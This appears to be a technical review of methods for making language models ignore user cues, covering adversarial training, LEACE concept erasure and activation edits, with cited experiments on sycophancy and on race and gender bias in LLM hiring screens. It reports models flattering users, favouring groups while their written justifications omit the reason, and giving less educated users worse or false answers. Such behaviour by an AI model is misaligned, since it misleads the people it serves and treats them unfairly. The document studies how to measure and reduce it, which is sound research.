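In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the adversary and the attacker had the same capacity, so capacity can't explain the gap between them. The obvious difference is that the attacker trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained on one that kept changing in response to it, as in the example where h changed sign. This is probably not the whole explanation, because if it were, giving the adversary time to catch up should have helped, and the head starts they tried didn't.

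### Adversarial removal in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments show the same pattern. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a simple logistic regression could still recover a considerable part of the protected attributes after adversarial training of models that predict age. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient reversal to hide attributes such as gender from recommender systems, and identifies unstable training as a central problem. To address this, it reverses the gradient only for users whose attribute the adversary currently predicts correctly. In the one-number example, this rule would stop the encoder from pushing h far past zero.

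The experiment closest to the chat-model proposal is in *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise hospital stays while an adversary was trained to predict the patient's recorded race from the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token. The test set contained five groups of equal size, so chance accuracy was 20%.

At the selected checkpoint, a fresh linear probe on that token was 20.3% accurate and a small neural network 20.6%, both indistinguishable from guessing. But the linear probe reached only 23.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was little to remove. When adversarial training continued from step 1,200 to step 2,000, the linear probe's accuracy rose back to 22.7%. Raising λ from 0.02 to 0.50 left its accuracy at 22.8% and halved the summaries' score for overlap with the doctors' own text, from 14.3 to 7.2.

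A linear probe on the average over all prompt tokens recovered race about 32% of the time, even at the checkpoint where the last token appeared to carry no information about it. Liu and colleagues then trained a stronger adversary on the average, but the probe's accuracy fell no lower than 30.8%. A classifier given only the generated summaries identified the patient's race 29.9% of the time, hardly less than the 30.6% for the model without fine-tuning and about the same as the 29.8% for summaries written by doctors.

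Race is spread throughout these notes, whereas a user's opinion may be in one sentence, so the numbers won't transfer, but the difference between tokens probably will. Removing the opinion from the last token's representation offers little protection if attention can still bring it in from the rest of the prompt.

### The accuracy cost when users are often right

Even a perfect adversary would cause errors if users' suggestions were related to the truth. Suppose A is correct for 70% of the users who suggest A and 30% of those who suggest B, so users in both groups are right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the model's predictions are independent of the suggestion, so it answers A at the same rate p in both groups.

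The correct answer is A for 70 of 100 users who suggest A and for 30 of 100 who suggest B. A model that answers A at the same rate p in both groups makes at least |70 − 100p| errors in the first and |100p − 30| in the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4 for any p. If it answers A half the time, it gets at least 20% wrong in each group. If it answers A 70% of the time, it may make no errors in the first group but gets at least 40% wrong in the second.

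Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general result. In the notation used here:

err(A) + err(B) ≥ | P(y = A | c = A) − P(y = A | c = B) |

Here err(A) and err(B) are the model's error rates for users who suggest A and for users who suggest B. The proof uses the fact that the rate at which a model gives an answer can't differ from the rate at which that answer is correct by more than the model's error rate. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the gap, which is 0.2 in the example.

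The bound holds even for a model that can answer every question correctly. If it did so, it would answer A to 70% of one group and 30% of the other. An adversary could then infer the user's suggestion from the model's answer with 70% accuracy, so the adversarial loss would penalise the correct answers.

The damage can also exceed this bound. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs are numbers between −1 and 0 in one domain and between 1 and 2 in the other. The correct label is 1 for everything between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise, so one simple rule classifies both domains perfectly. An encoder can make the domains indistinguishable by shifting both intervals onto the range from 0 to 1. After this shift, every point that should get label 1 in one domain should get label 0 in the other, so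 any classifier's error rates in the two domains sum to 1. Label 1 is equally common in both domains, so the bound from base rates would be zero.

Zhao and colleagues also ran gradient reversal on digit images from three datasets with different digit frequencies. In all four transfers they plot, accuracy on the new dataset rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original dataset kept improving. This fits the theory, although the runs don't isolate the digit frequencies as the cause.

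Elazar and Goldberg's results support the same conclusion. They repeated the emoji experiment on data in which race and sentiment were correlated. Five adversaries lowered task accuracy by 8.0 points, from 79.5% to 71.5%, compared with 3.6 points on the balanced tweets.

The bound doesn't apply to paired invariance, which compares only versions of the same question. A model that would answer every question correctly without a suggestion makes no errors if suggestions don't change its activations. Its answers still correlate with the suggestions, but only because the two groups of users asked different questions. Zhao and Gordon's theorem assumes that this correlation is zero, which paired invariance doesn't require.

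Invariance to user cues lowers accuracy on questions the model can't answer alone, where following the user would be right 70% of the time in this example. Later experiments on consistency training measured this loss directly.

### Conditional and counterfactual invariance

A less drastic repair keeps the comparison between groups but makes it only among questions with the same correct answer:

P(h | C = c, Y = y) = P(h | Y = y) for every c and y

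Invariance to user cues can be required only among questions with the same correct answer. A model that knows every answer can meet this condition, because its activations are allowed to differ between questions where A is correct and questions where B is correct. In adversarial training, the adversary would receive the correct answer as an extra input, so training would not reward the model for removing that information from its activations. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposed matching distributions within each label for this reason. The drawback for sycophancy is that this method needs an answer key, which many questions lack.

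Trainers have to choose between the overall and the conditional version. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the two are incompatible whenever the attribute is associated with the task, even if the only aim is to defeat linear probes. The 70/30 example shows why. Take any linear score computed from the activations, and let its average be m(A) on questions where A is correct and m(B) where B is correct. Under conditional invariance, these averages don't depend on the suggestion. The overall averages are then:

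- users who suggest A: 0.7 m(A) + 0.3 m(B)
- users who suggest B: 0.3 m(A) + 0.7 m(B)

The difference is 0.4 × (m(A) − m(B)). Overall invariance requires it to be zero, so m(A) must equal m(B), and the average score no longer distinguishes the correct answers.

He and colleagues found the practical consequence in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for one. After they erased the tube across all patients with a closed-form method, an attack on the vectors did worse at detecting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis alone. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing it separately within each diagnosis leaked about as much within diagnoses, and recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with the overall method.

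Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from individual texts. They write X(z) for a text as it would have been if the attribute had been z, with everything else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

For a chat model, this means the answer to a question is the same whether the user suggests A or B. It is like paired invariance, but it applies to outputs and compares one cue with another.

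Most datasets contain only one version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what counterfactual invariance implies for the data as a whole, which depends on how the data arose. If the label affects the text, as a reviewer's rating affects the review, predictions must be independent of the attribute among texts with the same label. If the text affects the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, predictions must be independent of the attribute across all texts if a common cause links the attribute to the label.

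They tested this by fine-tuning BERT, an earlier language model, with a penalty for either conditional or overall dependence. In clothing reviews, they marked the words "the" and "a" so that the marks correlated with the rating, a case where the label shapes the text. When they switched the marks, the model with the conditional penalty changed its prediction in 1.4% of reviews. The lowest rate with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty badly reduced accuracy. In a test with unmarked reviews where the label again shaped the text, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did.

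Neither condition guarantees counterfactual invariance, because both concern groups of texts. The earlier model that gave in to the user on half of its hundred questions satisfies both. Its answers are independent of the suggestion overall, and among questions with the same correct answer the suggestion never varies, so the answers can't depend on it. Veitch and colleagues add that it isn't obvious how to extend their analysis to question answering.

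Experimenters can avoid this difficulty for many user cues. Veitch and colleagues needed conditions on groups because counterfactual versions of a text are often hard to obtain. With a cue such as "I believe the answer is A", an experimenter can create the counterfactual version by deleting or changing one sentence, then train on the pair directly, without an adversary or an answer key. Opinions that a user reveals gradually over a long conversation are much harder to edit out.

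## Linear concept erasure and the information that survives it

Concept erasure can show that an attribute is gone, at least for linear probes, whereas an adversary's failure to detect the attribute can't. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits its activations with a fixed formula, which researchers fit once on labelled examples and then apply every time the model runs.

### From repeated projections to one formula

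Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They train a linear probe to predict the attribute, then project every activation onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions that don't affect its prediction. A new probe can often still beat chance using other directions, so they train another, project again, and repeat.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can delete a large part of the activation. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of it to remove part of speech from BERT. This deleted 360 of 768 dimensions, and a linear probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needed to delete only 17. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also found LEACE more precise. In two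 of its three cases, deleting random directions hurt the model more than INLP did, so researchers could not attribute the damage from INLP to the loss of the property.

### The guarantee and the smallest edit

Let h be an activation, and let C be 1 if the user suggests A and −1 if the user suggests B. Belrose and colleagues prove that these statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe predicts C with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. (Convex losses include the ones researchers normally use to train linear probes.)
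- The average activation is the same for users who suggest A as for users who suggest B.
- Every component of h has zero covariance with C.

Activations that meet these conditions are "linearly guarded". Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average output for the users who suggest A equals its output at that group's average activation, and with a convex loss, replacing varied outputs with their average never raises the loss. If both groups have the same average activation, the probe can therefore do no better than one that gives everyone the same output. If the averages differ, a probe can lower its loss by putting a small weight on the direction of the difference.

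LEACE brings the covariance to zero. Write μ for the mean of h, Σ for its covariance matrix, and s for the vector of covariances between the components of h and C. The formula is:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

W is the inverse square root of Σ. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along Ws, the direction that covaries with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, and provided Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to:

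r(h) = h − s × ĉ / Var(ĉ), where ĉ = sᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here ĉ is the best linear prediction of C from the activation, relative to its average. LEACE estimates how strongly each activation indicates one suggestion over the other, then subtracts s in proportion to that estimate.

No smaller edit of this kind (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) would be enough. Let d be what the edit subtracts. The original activation has covariance s with C and the edited one must have none, so d must have covariance s with C. Any variation in d that is uncorrelated with ĉ makes the edit larger without contributing to that covariance. The smallest d therefore varies only with ĉ, and the required covariance fixes its slope at s / Var(ĉ). This reasoning applies to each component and to every weighted sum of components, so LEACE minimises the average squared change under any weighting of them.

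The guarantee covers the data used to fit the formula. As He and colleagues point out, a linear probe that scores at chance on that data is not evidence of protection, because the formula guarantees that result.

### An opinion on one axis and an opinion in a product

Suppose that, for the question about nuclear power (A) and coal (B), an activation has two components, h₁ and h₂, and takes four equally common values. The table compares two ways these values could encode the user's suggestion.

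| Activation | Single-axis code | After LEACE | Product code | After LEACE | h₁ × h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | (0, 1) | A | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | A | (0, −1) | B | (1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | B | (0, 1) | B | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | B | (0, −1) | A | (−1, −1) | 1 |

In the single-axis code, h₁ encodes the suggestion and h₂ is unrelated to it. The mean is (0, 0), Σ is the identity matrix and s is (1, 0), so ĉ equals h₁ and the formula subtracts (h₁, 0). Afterwards both groups of users have the same two activations equally often, so no probe of any kind can recover the suggestion.

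In the product code, the sign of h₁ × h₂ encodes the suggestion. The average activation is (0, 0) for both groups, so the activations already satisfy the guarantee, s is (0, 0), and LEACE subtracts nothing. But a quadratic probe that multiplies the two components gets 1 for every A and −1 for every B, so it recovers the suggestion perfectly.

The guarantee also applies to loss, not accuracy. The linear rule "predict A if h₁ + h₂ is above 1" still gets three of the four activations right. Ordinary probe training wouldn't produce this rule, because a probe that ignores the activation has the lowest loss.

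A language model's feed-forward layers are nonlinear and could compute something close to such a product. Even a linear readout can reveal the suggestion if it has enough outputs. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) demonstrates this with the same four-quadrant pattern. If four outputs have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the largest output identifies the quadrant, which determines the suggestion. Each output is a linear function of the activation, but picking the largest is a nonlinear step. This can't happen with only two outputs, under assumptions that include rounding the classifier's probabilities to two values.

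They tested this on short biographies encoded by BERT, after a linear method had reduced classifiers' accuracy on gender to within 2% of the majority rate. They then deliberately trained classifiers to make gender recoverable from the chosen output alone, and four to eight outputs were enough to recover almost all of it. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished two professions leaked far less information about gender. But a chat model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the protection for two outputs doesn't carry over to it.

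Belrose and colleagues saw a related effect in an ordinary classifier that chooses among many professions. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies cut the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. This can happen because linear guardedness doesn't prevent differences between women and men within a profession.

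### Later layers that rebuild the attribute

Later layers can also restore information that was erased at an earlier one. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the later layers. When they edited one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than without the edit. Edits in the second half of the network reduced accuracy more, by 16.6 to 46.4 points.

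Masking the word itself, so that BERT had to infer it from context, changed the results. Removing part of speech at the second layer then left probes on later layers with 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, not far above the 31.8% from always guessing the most common tag. This is probably because later layers can still work out a word's part of speech when the word is visible. Sycophancy resembles the unmasked case, since the user's statement stays in the prompt.

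LEACE has the same problem. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They erased a galaxy's spatial extent from the token-averaged output of the first of 12 blocks. A linear probe's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.903 to 0, but right after the attention step in the next block it was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the edit.

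The edit still had an effect at the end of the network, where the R² of a probe for the galaxy's redshift (an indicator of its distance) fell by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control edit fitted to shuffled labels. The rebuilt information therefore did not fully replace what the edit had removed. For a chat model, this means a one-layer edit could weaken the influence of the user's opinion even if a probe can fully recover the opinion one layer later.

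### The cost of scrubbing every layer

Belrose and colleagues proposed "concept scrubbing" to stop later layers from using an attribute rebuilt after erasure. The method fits LEACE at the first layer, edits the activations there, passes the edited activations to the second layer, and repeats this through the last layer. Each edit changes the activations that later layers produce, so formulas fitted separately on the unedited model might not erase the attribute completely.

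They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. The table gives the loss for four of them in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is an older linear method that doesn't adjust for correlations between components. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
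|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no harm, so the number of deleted dimensions can't explain the increase in prediction error. Much of that increase is probably the intended effect of erasing part of speech, because a model that can't distinguish nouns from verbs will predict words badly. But LEACE left Pythia 12B worse at predicting words than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use the topic of a text, so some of the increase probably has another cause.

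Erasing a user's opinion could degrade the model much less than erasing part of speech. Part of speech matters for nearly every word and takes up 17 dimensions per layer, while a choice between two suggestions takes up one. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives some support for this, since removing syntactic information with LEACE only slightly reduced a model's ability to translate single words from English to Japanese, a task that doesn't need syntax. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower concepts than part of speech, with measures of behaviour as well as loss.

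### Damage to features that correlate with the cue

Erasure can also remove information that the task needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, ran INLP on classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, so a precise method should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy.

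The cause is the probe that INLP relies on. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier, a probe can use correlated task features even if the concept's own features would classify every example correctly, because using both widens the margin between the classes. INLP then deletes a direction that mixes the concept with the task.

Stopping the projections early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the unwanted concept. In a synthetic test, the classifier had to detect number words, the unwanted concept was sentence length, and the two labels agreed in 80% of examples. When accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any projection.

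LEACE doesn't train a probe, but correlation can also make it alter information it should keep. Suppose users are right 70% of the time, and an activation consists of the user's suggestion c and the correct answer y, each 1 for A and −1 for B. The suggestion has not changed the model's representation of the answer, so y is always accurate. Since c and y have a covariance of 0.4, the activation's covariance with c is (1, 0.4). LEACE subtracts (c, 0.4c) and leaves (0, y − 0.4c).

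| Correct answer | User suggests | Answer component before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0.6 |
| A | B | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | A | −1 | −1.4 |
| B | B | −1 | −0.6 |

The average for users who suggest A is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.4, which is zero, and the average for those who suggest B is also zero, so the linear guarantee holds. But all four values differ, so a nonlinear probe can read the suggestion from a component that the user had not influenced before the edit. If later layers treat a higher value as stronger evidence for A, a user's suggestion of A now counts as evidence against A.

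He and colleagues found leakage of this kind in 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs. After LEACE, the erased attribute was still detectable among images with the same task label in all four vision models they tested. Results from the usual test across all images differed more from results within each label when the two attributes were more strongly associated. Their incompatibility theorem implies that SPLINCE, a method that protects the covariance between activations and the task label, must leave some of this leakage whenever the attribute and the label are associated.

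Experimenters can avoid the problem for suggested answers by assigning the suggestions at random when fitting the formula. The covariance between c and y is then zero, so LEACE deletes only c. The same formula would still leave y intact if it were later applied to users who are right 70% of the time.

### Nonlinear erasure and the limit on what it can keep

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no tractable edit could hide an attribute from every nonlinear probe without destroying the activations, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. Researchers have since come closer to such an edit than the conjecture suggests. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a sequence of small networks to reduce the statistical dependence between a text's vector and the attribute. Their measure of dependence also captures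 nonlinear relationships, and with a suitable choice of functions it is zero only if the vector and attribute are independent. After each network, they rearrange the vector to make useful information easier to preserve in the next round.

This brought the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes down to about chance. Earlier methods, including some nonlinear ones, had not done so. On vectors from a fine-tuned BERT, the best earlier method left probe accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance for race in tweets and gender in biographies. With BERT's original weights and no task labels, it left accuracy 8 to 12 points above chance.

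When task labels were available, erasing gender from the vectors of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model only mildly reduced its accuracy at predicting professions, while BERT and GPT-2 lost more. Akbari and colleagues conclude that this trade-off between erasure and accuracy partly reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, as well as how the two are related in the world. The trade-off worsened when they made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in the data.

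These results don't refute the conjecture, since some untested probe might still succeed. They also concern vectors that researchers extract from a model and give to a new classifier. The method expresses its output in new coordinates, which the language model's next layer was not trained to process, so the method doesn't yet provide an edit that a chat model could use while it writes an answer.

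*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead uses a projection that matches the groups' distributions. It found that the attribute became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions, so hiding it better again meant discarding more of the vector.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information any method could keep. Let Z be the edited activation, and suppose it carries no information at all about the attribute C. Then the information it can retain about the original activation h has an upper limit:

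I(Z; h) ≤ H(h | C)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about h that remains once C is known. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two that occur only when the user suggests A and two that occur only when the user suggests B. Identifying one of the four takes two bits, and knowing the suggestion leaves one bit of uncertainty, so perfect erasure can keep at most one bit. Pairing each A activation with a B activation and mapping both to the same output reaches this limit. This works when the two groups have the same set of probabilities. If they don't, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information.

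In experiments on synthetic data, INLP and LEACE preserved most of the other information but left the attribute recoverable. Two nonlinear methods hid the attribute but also removed much of the other information. The pairing method reached the limit when the groups had matching distributions, but it requires knowing those distributions, which researchers can only estimate for real activations.

The limit also concerns only the number of bits, regardless of their usefulness. In the example, any pairing keeps one bit, even a pairing that merges activations from unrelated questions. For user cues, an experimenter can create a sensible pairing by asking the same question once with suggestion A and once with suggestion B. Mapping both versions to the same activation removes the suggestion and keeps the information about the question.

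### What erasure would need for a user cue

To erase a cue such as "I believe the answer is A", an experimenter would collect prompts with randomly assigned suggestions, label each with the option the user names, and fit LEACE to activations at several layers. A four-option question would require deleting up to three directions per layer. The edit would have to cover every token, including those in the cue, which could stop the model from reporting what the user said.

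The labels determine what LEACE erases, so they have to state which option the user favours, not just whether the prompt contains a cue. Suppose that suggesting A moves a component up by 1 and suggesting B moves it down by 1. If both suggestions are equally common, the average shift is zero, so the component has no covariance with the label "contains a cue" and LEACE leaves it unchanged.

Other cues would need their own labels, such as political identity for "I have voted Green all my life", or claimed expertise. Erasing suggested answers might also do little about "Are you sure?", whose effect Chen and colleagues traced largely to different attention heads. Erasure by attribute therefore needs a labelled list of cues, and its guarantee doesn't cover opinions that users convey through unlisted cues.

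Training on pairs of clean and cued prompts would not need such labels. Kumar and colleagues suggest that paired inputs are more promising than probe-based removal. They caution that the result depends on how varied the pairs are, so the training would still need a wide range of cues.

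## Removing race and gender from the activations of hiring models

Concept erasure is useful against sycophancy only if the language model still performs its task well during the edit. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on models that screen job applicants. They neutralised race and gender in the models' activations and measured whether identical résumés then had the same chance of an interview. The cue in this case is the applicant's identity rather than the user's opinion.

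### Bias that came back with realistic detail

The model reads a job description and a résumé and decides whether to interview the applicant. Karvonen and Marks used more than a hundred real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, so the same résumé appeared under the name Tamika Williams in one prompt and Todd Baker in another. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups with otherwise identical résumés.

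Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement on equal opportunity. The instructions seemed to work in sparse prompts, where the average race gap was less than 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from about 2 points to more than 11, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference.

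When the commercial models wrote a short justification before deciding, the race gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. The justifications never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4, using its longer reasoning mode, changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the same preference for women in five models that read Japanese résumés, again despite an instruction to ignore name and gender. Nobody appears to have repeated the internal edit on a hiring task.

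### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks computed the race and gender directions from a separate, synthetic set of short decision scenarios. At each layer, they took the average activation for each of two groups, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each component of the difference by its standard deviation. Scaled to length 1, the result is the direction u. For one attribute, the edit to an activation v is:

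v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If White applicants average 5 and Black applicants 3, the edit moves every activation's position along u to 4. It runs at every layer and on every token, for race and gender together. Setting the position to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

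This edit gives a weaker guarantee than LEACE, which makes the groups' average activations equal. Dividing by the standard deviations generally means that u doesn't point along the difference between the averages, so the edit leaves part of that difference in place. For example, if the difference is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u points along (1, 0.5) and the edited averages still differ by (−0.2, 0.4). A linear probe can then still do better than guessing, by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues.

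Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to remove every trace of the concepts. They report no test of whether a probe could still detect race or gender in the activations after the edit, so their results are evidence only about output invariance.

### Equal interview rates at a different level

The table gives interview rates with the Meta text in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions, and accuracy on the MMLU exam.

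| Model | White / Black applicants, no edit | White / Black applicants, edited | MMLU, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% | 79.9% to 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% | 73.2% to 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% | 77.3% to 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% | 75.7% to 75.2% |

The edit brought the average race gap below 1 point in every model. The largest gender gap, in Mistral, fell from 6.8 points to 2.4. With General Motors as the employer and an instruction to be highly selective, race gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points shrank to 0.6 or less.

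The edit also worked on a cue that was not a name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but directions learned from names in one dataset transferred to a different signal in another. This is encouraging for user cues, which people can word in many ways.

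Results for individual instructions differ somewhat from the averages. With the legal reminder, Mistral went from favouring Black applicants by 14.4 points to favouring White applicants by 3.2. With an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B's preference for women grew from 3.6 points to 5.4. Each rate comes from only about 220 decisions, so some of this variation is noise.

A more serious problem is that the edit changed the overall interview rate. Gemma-3 12B had interviewed 48% of one group and 59% of the other, and after the edit it interviewed about 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, and in the sparse prompts the overall rate moved by at most 1.8 points. But closing the gap between the groups doesn't explain why both rates rose above 59%. Testing whether the edited model ignored names would require its decisions on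 the same résumés without names, but the study compares the groups only with each other.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) did include such a baseline. GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B made decisions about matters such as loans and promotions, with and without the person's race and gender. Each answer was scored as the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". Adding race and gender changed this score by an average absolute amount of 3.85 in GPT-4.1 and 1.34 in Qwen. Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the differences between groups, but moved the answers further from those given without that information, to average distances of 4.64 and 2.49.

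A model can therefore treat groups more equally while moving away from what it would have decided without the cue. For sycophancy, the relevant comparison is with the model's answer to the prompt without the cue, because the aim is to recover that answer.

### What makes hiring an easy case

The employer has ruled out race and gender as factors in hiring decisions, so any effect they have is an error, and the model doesn't need to weigh them. By contrast, a user's "I believe the answer is A" may be evidence, and a user's preference may be part of the question.

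In hiring, the cue is also just a name, a pronoun or a college, which an experimenter can swap without changing the qualifications. The output is a single yes or no, so a gap in interview rates is easy to measure. A sycophantic reply, however, can shift its emphasis, leave out an objection or praise the user without changing the final verdict.

Applicants are also third parties, whereas sycophancy concerns the person the model is talking to. Christian and Mazor tested for bias toward the user with 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about dirty dishes. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts, and they swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side". Labelling a party as the user's side raised its score relative to its opponent's by 16.1 in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 overcorrected when told not to be sycophantic, showing a bias of 5.9 against the user.

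Christian and Mazor then showed each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself that hadn't been told which side was the user's. Qwen followed this blind verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, but both followed it more often when it favoured the user. A model that still has information about which side is the user's can therefore override a blind verdict, which is a reason to act on the activations directly.

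### Answers that depend on who is asking

Telling a model the user's political group can be enough to change the political slant of its replies. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on news events that bore on 450 policy dilemmas. Some prompts described the user's political group, some included a personal argument for one side, and some did both. A panel of three models, two of them from the 13, rated each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

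All 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The table gives the difference between replies to right-leaning and left-leaning users for two of the models.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Kimi's answers moved away from opinions that users stated, but strongly towards opinions suggested by their identity. Across the 13 models, the more a user's identity moved a model's answers, the less stated opinions tended to move them (rank correlation −0.76). Training that removes the effect of "I believe the answer is A" may therefore do nothing to reduce the effect of "I have voted Green all my life".

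A user's identity can even influence a model more than what the user has said. When a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right. This is stereotyping more than agreement, since the model moved away from the only opinion the user had given.

The set-up probably exaggerates how much a passing remark would matter. The prompts included a full profile of the group and asked for an analysis for a user with that background, which encourages models to tailor their answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), cited in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), also found that models reduce their liberal bias when the user is conservative.

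Evidence on education and nationality is older. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) describes tests with pairs of user biographies that differed only in education. A Claude model of the time was significantly less accurate for less educated users, especially those from Iran, while GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Giving users a worse answer is sycophancy only if the answer is also what they believe or want, but output invariance would rule out both sycophancy and this gap in accuracy.

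### Editing the model's picture of its user

If a model holds an internal profile of the user, an experimenter could edit that profile instead of handling each cue separately. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with 94% to 98% accuracy. To change the profile, they added the weights of similar probes to the activations in layers 20 to 29. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

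The probe accuracies are weaker evidence than they look. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only the words of the conversations scores 92% to 98% on the same attributes, so the probes may be detecting wording rather than a profile of the user. The changed answer about flights is better evidence that these directions, whatever they represent, affect the model's answers.

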